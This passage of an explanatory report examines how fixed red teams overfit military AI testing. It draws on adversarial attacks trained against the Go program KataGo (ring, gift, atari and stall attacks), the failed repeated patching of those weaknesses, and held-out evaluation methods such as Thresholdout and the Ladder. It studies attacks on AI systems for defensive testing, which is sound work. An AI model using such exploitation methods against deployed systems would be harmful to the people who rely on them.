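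Amateurs beat the same attacker, which plays badly in every other respect, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness, presumably because strong players had no reason to build such odd positions. A Go expert on the research team later learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

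### Patching against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from positions taken from the ring attack, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that by December 2023, KataGo never lost to the original attacker that had prompted the patch.

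The researchers then resumed the attacker's training, this time against the patched program. This raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computing power as the defence, or 13% if all of the attacker's earlier training is counted. The retrained attacker used only a slight variant of the ring. It won less often when KataGo searched more, taking 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

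Wu added positions from the retrained attacker to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the researchers then trained another attacker against the version released that May. The table shows how often attackers won against three patched versions. The earlier attackers are those whose positions Wu had already used in training.

| KataGo version | Earlier attacker | Retrained attacker, 4,096 visits |
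|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 0% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 3% | 75% |

A fixed red team would have produced only the middle column. (The 0% for May 2023 comes from 50 games at 32 visits.) The attackers trained for different lengths of time and in different ways, so the rising figures on the right don't show that KataGo was getting weaker. The attacker trained against the May 2024 version also beat the December 2023 version in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the attacker built for that version did, so the weakness it used existed before the last patch. Retraining that attacker took 293 GPU-days, each equal to a day's work by one graphics processor of a standard type, while KataGo's own training had taken about 41,500 by then.

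Tseng and colleagues also took an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered the ring, and trained it against the December 2023 version to look for a different attack. The copy learned what they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell steeply above about 1,000 visits.

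This weakness probably predates the patches. When Wu checked older versions of KataGo, he found that they misjudged the same positions. The gift attacker won no games against the 2022 version, even at 4 visits, probably because it had learned to reach those positions only against the December 2023 version.

### The nine-round cycle

Wu's patches drew on a small set of positions, many of them written by hand. To see whether a more thorough process would do better, Tseng and colleagues ran their own cycle, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attacker. In each round they first retrained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. When its win rate stopped rising, they froze the defender and retrained the attacker to beat it. They stopped after nine rounds, when their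 computing budget ran out.

The defender did very well against the attackers it had trained against. In each round it learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The ninth defender also beat all eight earlier attackers in the cycle, probably because the games from every previous round stayed in its training data, as in a hall of fame.

The repairs weakened the program's ordinary play only slightly. The researchers estimate the final defender's Elo rating at 5,017 with 4,096 visits, 107 points below the original KataGo. The highest human rating on record at the time was 3,877. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would beat the final defender about once in 700 games.

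Attackers trained against the final defender won far more often than that:

| Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker in the cycle | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stall" attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

The atari and stall attackers were trained outside the cycle, without access to the eight earlier defenders. The atari attacker started from the same early copy as the gift attacker but learned its own ring attack. A stone is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move, and this attacker leaves many of its stones in that position. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender. The stall attacker started from the finished ring attacker and opens the game by passing several times.

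The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat when those defenders had 16 or more visits. A sponsor might have wrongly taken any of these rounds as proof that the program was safe. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer than those three, later beat every defender in the cycle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three attackers had probably got stuck during training, and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the last defender.

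Even an attacker from outside the cycle could have misled testers. The attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo had never trained against the cycle's defenders, and it won only 5% against the final one. The defenders improved against it over the first four rounds and then levelled off, so some of the early gains carried over to an unfamiliar attacker. A tester who used only this attacker would have found almost no generalisation gap in the final defender, even though the atari attacker could beat that defender four times in five at 512 visits. The ninth attacker would have been a much more revealing test of the December 2023 version, which it had never played before and beat in 36% of games at 4,096 visits.

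### Fixing instances and fixing a class

The attackers in the cycle varied the ring. The second put a very large group of stones inside it. The fourth, fifth and sixth used a small group at the edge of their own territory. The ninth settled on a small diamond shape. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the group in the middle before the ring falls defeats every version. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can find the right defence almost every time.

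A class of weakness here is a set of attacks that share a cause and that one correct defence would stop. The final defender had learned to beat at least eight instances of the ring attack but still lost to the next one. It had not learned the general defence, which a beginner can understand from a short explanation.

The rule about passing, by contrast, blocked a whole class of attacks, because it forbids a pass in every position where passing could lose the game, whatever trick the attacker uses. KataGo also played about as well with the rule as without it. But the researchers could write such a rule only because they understood the fault exactly and could define a harmless pass precisely. A comparable fix for the ring attack would need a reliable way to tell whether a ring of any size and shape is safe. For the interceptor drone, retraining on more videos of dives resembles the nine rounds.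 Adding a second camera that always points up is closer to the passing rule, because it removes the reason steep dives work.

The defender seems to have learned something general, since it made early progress against the attacker from outside the cycle and the atari and stall attackers did poorly at 4,096 visits. Nine rounds may have been too few to teach it a general defence. The researchers say on their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy", and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle was the compute needed to find those attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defenders. The experiment did not test whether more varied attackers would teach a general defence.

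The type of network might also be at fault. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues checked this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional network is not the sole cause. The researchers suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may gain little from exploring such positions.

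### Which conditions a red team or an enemy would share

The figure of under 5% makes the atari attack sound easier than it was, because it is a share of about 28,300 GPU-days, of which 21,700 went to training the original KataGo. The nine rounds of repair added about 4,400, nearly all of it spent on training attackers. The atari attacker used 1,401 GPU-days, about a third as much as the whole repair effort. The cycle did make the program harder to attack. The atari attacker could win reliably only when the defender's search was limited, and its progress then stalled, whereas the original ring attacker had quickly learned to beat the unpatched KataGo at high search.

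How reassuring this is for a military developer depends on how much time the system has to compute. A planning tool that runs overnight would have time for eight times as much search, but an interceptor in the last seconds before impact probably would not.

The attackers also had as much practice as the researchers' budget allowed, against a frozen copy whose network they could query at will. A programme's own red team could have the same access if the developers gave it the software and a good simulator. Pilots on a test range have far less access, as does an enemy without a working copy. But the enemy can keep probing a fielded system, because it stays the same between updates.

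Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on both research teams, studied the games of the attacker trained against the May 2024 version, copied its attack, and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Other attacks were harder to copy. One variant of the ring took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he never made the gift attack work at 256 visits or above. People have also used the original ring attack against other Go programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An enemy who cannot buy a system might likewise develop an attack on a similar one that he can buy, then try it on his real target.

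All nine attackers in the cycle descended from the original ring attacker, and even the atari attacker grew out of an early copy of it. Of the experiment's conditions, this is the one a fixed military red team is most likely to share, since five pilots from one training course have a common background that an enemy's pilots lack. Nine related attackers may also have taught the defender less than nine unrelated ones would have, so the result is better evidence of the effect of a fixed red team than of the best that repeated testing could achieve.

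### KataGo's robustness since 2024

The most relevant follow-up changes the network instead of adding more attacks to the training. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. The researchers played 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times each, against the original attacker. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against an ordinary convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

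Both networks had learned from human games and had not trained against the attacker, so the improvement cannot be a patch fitted to that attacker. This makes the result more convincing than KataGo's 0% after patching. However, both networks were much smaller than KataGo's, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. The vision transformer had also looked safe against the original attacker until Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker.

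*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these attacks as ways to exploit KataGo. The program keeps changing, and in the 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5 its developers invite volunteers to donate computing power for further training. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began to release that month. No published study appears to have trained a new attacker against those networks or their successors, so it is uncertain whether the weakness remains. Retrained attackers beat all three patched versions that researchers tested in this way, which is a good reason not to assume that later training has removed the weakness.

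## Why test programmes keep the same red team

In the Go experiment, training new attackers took about 18 times as much computing as retraining the defenders. On a test range, a new opponent also needs aircraft, trained people and airspace. A programme may keep the same red team because it cannot get another. It may also prefer the same team, because a familiar opponent makes it easier to compare versions of the system and to predict that one will pass.

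### Scarce red teams and crowded ranges

According to the fiscal 2024 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the units that fly as the enemy have too few aircraft to represent a major power's fighters, and the aircraft need better radars and jammers. The Army has no fighters to test its air-defence radars against. Air Force jets based next to White Sands Missile Range used to help, but they have moved, so the Army has to borrow aircraft or wait for a large test event. A programme that has borrowed jets for two days is unlikely to use one of those days on a tactic that nobody has asked for.

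Cyber red teams, which attack computer networks, are also scarce. The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more of them to meet rising demand. A year earlier, DOT&E reported that cyber test teams lacked expertise in cloud systems, aircraft controls, satellite communications and attacks that use AI. A team without satellite expertise is likely to miss weaknesses in satellite links, even after repeated tests.

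Safety rules restrict opponents further. Target missiles may not fly directly at a crewed warship, so the Navy tests close-in defences on one decommissioned destroyer that it steers by remote control. Several classes of ship depend on that vessel for these tests, and DOT&E reports that it is nearing the end of its service life. In the same report, DOT&E warns that both US and enemy weapons now need more airspace than the open-air ranges have. Changing the red team would not let a range test an attack that needs more room than it has.

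### Simulated enemies that need approval

Programmes could use simulated enemies instead, since software is easy to copy, but simulation results normally count in an operational test only after a formal approval process. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out this process. Engineers first verify that the model works as designed, then validate it by checking that it matches the real thing closely enough. An official then accredits it for a particular use.

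Validating a model of an enemy weapon depends on intelligence, and few models are validated. According to DOT&E, recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships, which includes jamming the radars of incoming missiles, had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The Navy had no models of the foreign radars that find ships for those missiles. Engineers who have only two threat models to test against will soon know both very well.

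More threat models may not be available soon. DOT&E also reports that adversaries develop threats faster than the department can model them in detail. The Missile Defense Agency began work on a simulation of the whole US missile-defence system in 2018, then stopped funding it in fiscal 2024.

Physical copies of enemy equipment can be just as limited. Most radar emulators on US ranges and in laboratories transmit an enemy radar's signals but do not reproduce the processing behind them, including the logic that protects the real radar from jamming. Such an emulator is a script in the sense used earlier, because jamming that would force a real radar to change its behaviour does not change the emulator's.

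The approval process also favours opponents that behave in known ways. Validation compares a model with a real enemy, but a learning agent may discover a tactic that no enemy has used yet, so there is nothing to compare it with. Accreditation covers only a stated use, and a red team that changes its model substantially may have to seek approval again. These checks are still useful because they can catch simulator flaws that a trained attacker might exploit. A sensible compromise would be to validate the attacking drone's physics separately from its tactics, so that testers could let an agent invent new manoeuvres, provided that a real drone could fly them.

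### Contracts and schedules

A firm that agrees to build an interceptor needs to know what the interceptor must stop. As the first section explained, US programmes are expected to show how their systems perform against the threats listed in a validated document. If a contract pays for stopping steep dives, the firm has little reason to spend its own money on stopping low approaches. It could also fairly object if the government failed its interceptor for missing an attack that wasn't in the contract.

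The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls poorly chosen specifications and incentives a common cause of failure in machine learning. In its hypothetical example, if the contractor building a chemical weapons detector is rewarded for detecting attacks, training will penalise missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. A reward for beating a named red team could similarly distort an interceptor. The guidebook adds that reinforcement learning has no general performance measure beyond "success rate", which means little until somebody specifies the opponent.

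Schedules add to the pressure to keep the same red team. A major US programme cannot move beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported on its initial operational test, so a bad result can hold up production. A weakness that the test misses may not show for years. A manager who brings in an unfamiliar red team just before the test therefore risks an immediate delay for a benefit that may come after he has changed jobs.

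Even a willing manager cannot easily add a new attack at the last minute. For programmes that DOT&E oversees, DoD Instruction 5000.98 generally requires testers to submit their plan at least 30 days before the test. Once the test has begun, they need DOT&E's agreement to change anything in the approved plan. This prevents a programme from dropping an attack it expects to lose against. But if the plan specifies the red team's tactics in detail, a pilot who thinks of a better one during the test cannot fly it without that agreement. A plan could avoid this by reserving some sorties for attacks of the pilots' choosing.

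### The merits of a fixed opponent

A fixed red team makes progress much easier to measure. Suppose that five pilots fly 20 sorties each against one version of the interceptor and another 20 each against the next, and that the interceptor stops about 70% of them. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that its true score against individual pilots typically differs from the average by about 25 points. If a patch helps equally against every pilot, the differences between them cancel when the same five fly both times. The 95% margin of error on the improvement is then

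1.96 × √(2 × 0.147 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points, where 0.147 is the variance due to luck in a single sortie against a given pilot. If five different pilots fly against the second version, their variance of 0.063 no longer cancels:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.147 ÷ 100 + 2 × 0.063 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.33

Changing the red team raises the margin of error to 33 points. A real gain of 20 points would be clear against the same five pilots but indistinguishable from noise against a new team. Engineers who changed the red team every month might never learn which of their patches had worked. However, the smaller margin applies only to the improvement against those five pilots.

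A fixed opponent also suits regression testing, which checks whether a patch has broken something the system could do before. DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires programmes to plan for these tests, and the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems calls for automating them as far as possible. Automation favours scripted opponents over human pilots.

Some real enemies are also fairly stable. An army that has trained its officers in one doctrine and bought thousands of the same missile cannot replace both in a month. A red team that copies such an army accurately may prepare a system better than one that improvises attacks the army could never carry out. The risk is that the enemy changes, or that the red team copied it less accurately than the testers thought.

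### The resident enemy at Fort Irwin

Since the early 1980s, US Army units have travelled to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, to fight mock battles against an opposing force permanently based there. During the Cold War, this force copied the organisation and tactics of a Soviet motorised rifle regiment. Its soldiers knew the ground and practised the same battles month after month, and they usually won.

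Visiting units prepared for this opponent, and officers have long disagreed about whether that taught them to fight in general or to beat one regiment in one set of desert valleys. The 1991 Gulf War is little evidence of how much the training helped. US units quickly defeated an Iraqi army with mostly Soviet equipment, and veterans described the force at Fort Irwin as the harder opponent, but Iraq's army was also outmatched in the air and in the quality of its tanks.

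The opponent at Fort Irwin had been a reasonable copy of one enemy, but it did not closely resemble the one the Army fought in Iraq from 2003. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps during the invasion, told reporters that the enemy was a bit different from the one his forces had war-gamed against, because of Iraqi paramilitary fighters. His remark is only indirect evidence, since he was talking about war games and not Fort Irwin. The Army's response is stronger evidence. Over the next few years, it filled the training centre with mock villages, Arabic-speaking role players and mock insurgents who planted simulated bombs.

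Nobody measured a generalisation gap in either war, because nobody compared the same unit's results against the resident force and an unfamiliar one. Fort Irwin is still a useful precedent for weapons testing, since DoD Instruction 5000.98 encourages testers to use data from training exercises as much as possible. Testers who do so also have to accept the opponent used in the exercise.

### Missile-defence targets and decoys

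Missile defence tests are extremely expensive, so a programme cannot run enough of them to try many kinds of opponent. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system launches interceptors from Alaska and California to destroy long-range warheads in space. A single test in 2017 cost about $244 million. By the end of 2023 the system had hit its target in 12 of 21 intercept tests over more than two decades, an average of less than one test a year.

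In early tests, around 2000, the target was a mock warhead and one large decoy balloon. The balloon was much brighter in infrared than the warhead, and the developers knew in advance what both would look like. Critics, including the physicist Theodore Postol and the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that a real enemy would disguise the warhead or make the decoys resemble it. Officials replied that the programme first had to show it could hit a warhead in space at all, and would add harder decoys later.

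It makes sense to start with easy tests, because an interceptor that misses an easy target will not do better against a difficult one. But a hit in an easy test shows mainly that the guidance works. It is weak evidence that the system can pick out a warhead that an enemy has tried to hide, so the critics were right to object when supporters used early hits to argue for deployment.

Less famous targets raise the same problem. The Navy's GQM-163 imitates supersonic anti-ship missiles, but DOT&E reported in the 2024 edition that the target could not fly their evasive manoeuvres or the steep dives some of them make. DOT&E reported in the 2025 edition that the Navy was looking for ways to improve it. A ship could have a perfect record against this target without being tested against a missile that takes evasive action.

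The Navy also tests torpedoes against American countermeasures, the devices a submarine releases to confuse an incoming torpedo. DOT&E notes that foreign countermeasures work differently, so engineers could spend years designing a torpedo to ignore devices that no enemy has. DOT&E does not report that this has happened, but the existing tests could not reveal it if it had.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

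A red team with an inventive leader can still become predictable if the organisers restrict it enough. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation and involved about 13,500 participants. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red force, which represented a Middle Eastern state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the opposing blue force could not intercept them, then attacked its approaching fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. By most accounts, the simulation recorded 16 ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

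The organisers restored the ships and continued. They then restricted what red could do, including how it used its air defences, and Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest. He argued that the exercise had become scripted and would give false support to the new operating concepts it was meant to test.

The organisers denied rigging the result. They had thousands of troops and many aircraft available for a few weeks, and ending the exercise after the first attack would have wasted most of that time. Some also argued that the simulation had made the attack too easy, partly because the rules for the live exercise had placed the fleet unrealistically close to shore.

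Restoring the fleet was reasonable, just as a test range would launch another interceptor after the first one missed. The later restrictions are much harder to defend. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report that the restrictions eventually constrained red so tightly that the outcome was scripted and a blue victory assured. After that, blue's success could no longer show that its concepts worked against an enemy free to choose its own actions.

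Millennium Challenge shows why replacing the people on a red team may not be enough. A new commander under the same restrictions would have had little more freedom than Van Riper. The example is a single exercise, so it cannot show overfitting across test cycles.

### What current rules say about the adversary

DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires operational tests to use the latest intelligence and the full range of relevant threats a system is likely to meet during its life. It also limits the role of a contractor's staff in these tests. Its procedures do not limit how many times testers can use the same red team or require them to bring in a new one. The five house pilots could fly in every test of the interceptor as long as they represented the expected threat.

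The instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing after the initial operational test, as enemy tactics evolve. But it exempts two faster routes for buying weapons from follow-on testing. One covers urgent needs that the department can meet in under two years, which could easily include a cheap drone interceptor. Urgent programmes must still plan an assessment after deployment, although the instruction does not require a different opponent for it.

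The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, does not address reusing a red team, but its rules on data are relevant. It provides for an independent test set that testers withhold and a second set that developers and testers share so that they can evaluate each version consistently. The independent set should grow over time and include examples unlike the training data. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data when judging whether a test is adequate. Applying the same arrangement to opponents would preserve the benefits of a fixed red team and add a check on them, though the manual does not propose this.

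The Department of Defense's guidebook for AI-enabled systems comes closer to addressing the problem. It advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to look for the worst cases with "sequential red-teaming", in which the result of each test helps to choose the next. A red team that follows this advice cannot simply repeat its earlier attacks. But the automated search tools that the guidebook describes need an accredited simulator, so the same shortage of approved models limits their use. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later edition.

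The Department of Defense's separate guidebook for autonomous systems includes methods for automatically searching for unusual failures and varying the conditions in a simulator. A programme can decline the advice in either guidebook if money or time runs short. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the department has since added a manual on developmental testing for cybersecurity.

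Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It concentrates on accountability and managing risk throughout a system's life, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI. Those officers could insist on tests against an unfamiliar red team before they accept a system, but they would first have to recognise that reusing a familiar one is a risk.

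### Fewer overseers and faster fielding

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The cuts directly removed few red teams, because most of the people who play the enemy in tests work for other organisations. The greater risk is that test plans will get less scrutiny. DoD Instruction 5000.98 forbids operational testing of a programme under DOT&E's oversight until DOT&E has approved the plan. During that review, its staff can ask who will play red and whether the developers have already spent a year practising against them, but with half as many people they have less time to do so. Nobody has yet published a measurement of the effect. DOT&E says in the 2025 edition that it plans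 to study how recent reductions have affected the test workforce across the department.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. It lists delays from testing and certification among the barriers to fielding AI, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Congress requires operational testing of major programmes, so the board cannot waive it. But no law requires an unfamiliar red team, so a programme in a hurry can easily leave one out. Frequent updates also make an automated, fixed opponent more attractive, because it can test a new version overnight.

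The same strategy could also produce more varied opponents. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting both with and against AI-enabled systems. If those units also tested other programmes' systems, they could provide some of the unfamiliar opponents that test ranges lack. DARPA's COMBAT programme is another possible source. Either would help only if a test programme had time to face a new opponent and a reason to risk losing to it.

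## Held-out opponents and rotating red teams

A programme can check whether its patches work against unfamiliar opponents by withholding some opponents from the developers until a test, or by bringing in a new red team every few months. Both methods need opponents the developers have not seen, and each one they study reduces the supply.

### The held-out protocol

Testers should set up the protocol before development begins, because engineers cannot forget an attack once they have studied it. It has six steps:

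1. Testers group the available opponents by origin. Two opponents have the same origin if they come from one team, follow one doctrine or use one set of tools. Each group goes to development or to the held-out set as a whole.
2. An organisation with no stake in the system's success takes charge of the held-out opponents. This custodian keeps their tactics, scripts and software from the developers, and writes down the pass mark before the first test.
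3. The developers freeze the version they want tested and hand over a copy. Nobody changes a setting until the test is over.
4. The custodian runs the held-out opponents against the frozen version. The development opponents fly against it in the same week, so that a change in the weather does not look like a generalisation gap.
5. The custodian releases only as much of the result as the next decision requires.
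6. Once the developers have seen how an opponent attacks, the custodian retires it from the held-out set, and the developers may practise against it.

The fifth step is probably the hardest to enforce on a test range. The interceptor records video of every attacker it chases, and the firm's technicians may be standing beside the launcher. The custodian therefore has to keep the interceptor's memory as well as the official results, and soldiers or independent technicians have to launch the interceptor.

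### A budget of 12 opponents

Suppose the interceptor programme has 12 opponents, two from each of six teams. It gives the developers opponents 1 to 6, from three of the teams, and keeps opponents 7 to 10, from two others, for decision points, when the sponsor chooses whether to continue. It seals opponents 11 and 12, from the last team, until the acceptance test.

A random split would have been much worse. With the same group sizes, there would have been a 79% chance that at least one sealed opponent had a teammate among the development opponents. The developers would then have spent a year patching against that teammate's drones and habits.

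At the first decision point, opponents 7 and 8 fly, and 7 gets through on half its attacks. The custodian gives the developers the logs for 7 but withholds those for 8. When the developers have a patch, 8 flies again. Because 8 has the same training and tools as 7, this test shows whether the patch works against a similar opponent or only against the attacks in the logs. At the second decision point, 9 and 10 both get through, and the developers need the logs for both.

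| Stage | Development | Decision points | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After the first decision point | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| After the second decision point | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Only opponent 8 is left for decision points, and it has already flown twice. A third decision point would have no unused opponent unless the programme unsealed the last two, which will be tempting if a deadline is close.

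Two sealed opponents are enough to expose a badly overfitted system but too few to certify a good one. If the interceptor stops 90% of attacks by the development opponents and only 35% by each sealed one, the sponsor has a strong reason to stop. If it beats both sealed opponents, the earlier formula for perfect records lets the sponsor say with 95% confidence only that no more than 78% of opponents would beat it. Even this claim is too strong, because both sealed opponents come from one team. Two opponents from unrelated teams would reveal more, but the programme would have to find a seventh team.

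Holding opponents back also prevents the developers from using them to improve the system. After acceptance, the programme could release all 12 and retrain the interceptor, but the retrained version would not have been tested against any held-out opponent.

### Repair uses up the opponent

When a held-out opponent finds a weakness, the developers have to repair it, because nobody should send soldiers out with a known fault. They normally need to see the attack to do this. From then on, that opponent is a development opponent, and its next result shows only whether the patch worked. An opponent that is better at finding faults therefore stops being an independent check sooner.

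The loss is most serious at acceptance. If the sealed pair beats the interceptor, the sponsor can reject the interceptor, restrict its use, or order a repair and find another sealed pair. If each attempt has an even chance of failing, the programme will need two pairs on average, or four sealed opponents. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A weak version with a 20% chance of passing any one acceptance test has a 49% chance of passing at least one in three, so the final report should include the number of attempts the developer made.

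The custodian can slow the opponent's loss of value by describing the interceptor's failure without showing the attack. Engineers who are told "The camera loses targets that close from more than 60 degrees above" know what to work on but have to invent their own examples, which encourages them to repair the whole class of weakness. The opponent still loses some value, because the engineers now know that some opponent dives steeply. A clear description also does not guarantee a general repair. The Go researchers understood the ring attack well, but nine rounds of training did not remove the weakness.

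### What each kind of result gives away

The custodian can choose how much information to release after each test. Bits are a convenient unit for measuring this leak, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Released | What the developers learn | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the version is good enough, but not why | 1 bit per test |
| A score, such as 31 of 50 attacks stopped | How close it came, and whether the next version does better | Up to about 6 bits per test |
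| Full logs | How the attack worked and where the system failed | Everything the opponent did on those flights |

Even pass-or-fail results can reveal a held-out opponent's tactic if the developers can run enough tests. They could submit one version with the camera tilted up and another with it level, and infer from the two results whether the opponent approaches high or low. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. The custodian therefore has to limit the number of tests as well as the detail in each result.

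Sponsors need more detailed results than developers do. A sponsor deciding whether to fund another year of work should see the score against each held-out opponent, and can do so without sharing the scores with developers. However, a sponsor who uses the same scores to choose among four firms' interceptors is selecting for success against those particular opponents. This can produce overfitting even if no engineer sees the scores, so the acceptance test should use opponents that played no part in the choice.

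For most programmes, a reasonable rule would be to tell developers whether the system passed or failed, describe the fault after a failure, and release logs only when developers cannot make progress without them.

### The theory of limited reuse

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with data. A holdout set is data that analysts keep aside to check a finished model. If an analyst chooses k models in advance and scores them all on n held-out examples, the largest error in those scores grows roughly in line with

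√(log k ÷ n)

Going from 10 models to 1,000 raises it by about 73%. The growth can be much faster if the analyst uses each score to design the next model. In the worst case it follows

√(k ÷ n)

and the same increase in k makes the error ten times larger.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt demonstrate the worst case with an attack on a competition that asks for yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote, which adds together each set's small advantage over chance. In their simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden labels determined the public score. The combined guesses scored well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

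Honest analysts can also overfit to a holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 measurements, all random noise, and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time in the long run. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the label, used the holdout set to confirm them, and built a model from the 500 strongest. The model scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the measurements.

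To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout. In the version they call Thresholdout, the analyst never touches the holdout set but sends each question to a program that does the following:

1. It compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which the analyst already knew.
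3. If they differ by more than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added. It also deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, because checking a model that generalises uses up almost none of the holdout set's capacity for further checks. In the experiment with random noise, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad models Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set.

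Blum and Hardt's method, called the Ladder, suits a competition better. It remembers the best score so far. If a new entry beats that score by a clear margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so entrants cannot learn from small changes. With k entries, its worst-case error grows no faster than

(log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

and going from 10 entries to 1,000 raises that limit by about 44%. The guarantee weakens if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of held-out data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Four contractors who compared their results from one held-out set would create much the same problem.

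A custodian could run the Ladder for the interceptor by announcing a new score only when a version stops clearly more held-out attacks than any earlier one. But the custodian would then announce nothing when a version got worse against held-out opponents, which is what the programme most needs to know. The custodian would have to watch for declines separately and warn the sponsor.

### Why the guarantees fail with few opponents

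These methods assume a large holdout set, and four opponents are far too few. Dwork and colleagues show that releasing b bits can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2^b. Combined with a standard limit on sampling error, this gives a 95% guarantee that the average held-out score lies within

ε = √((b × ln 2 + ln 40) ÷ 2n)

of the system's true average over all opponents, where n is the number of held-out opponents drawn at random. In percentage points, the guarantee is:

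| Bits released | 10,000 opponents | 100 opponents | 4 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 14 | 68 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 23 | more than 100 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 60 | more than 100 |

These are worst cases, and the actual error will usually be smaller. But with four opponents, the guarantee is nearly useless before the custodian releases any information, and completely useless after ten bits. Flying each opponent more often does not help, because the number of opponents sets the limit, as it did for the margin of error earlier. A large library of software opponents could make the guarantee useful if they were not near-copies of one another.

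Another difficulty, besides small numbers, is that Thresholdout and the Ladder both treat held-out examples as independent draws from the population that matters, which red teams are not. Protecting a holdout set therefore limits the error from luck and repeated use, but not the error from held-out red teams that don't resemble the enemy.

The examples in a holdout set also stay the same however often analysts query them, whereas a pilot who failed last month will try something else. If the interceptor's score against a held-out team falls from 70% to 55%, the interceptor may have become weaker or the team may have improved. Flying the old frozen version of the interceptor against the same team again can distinguish these explanations. Frozen software opponents avoid the problem, but they never adapt.

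Thresholdout also saves the least budget when the system is overfitted. If the interceptor stops 90% of development attacks and 40% of held-out ones, the gap exceeds the threshold on every question, so every question uses up some of the budget. The methods are most useful to a programme with thousands of simulated opponents and a system that already generalises fairly well. A programme with four human teams can still limit and count the information it releases, but the guarantee won't apply.

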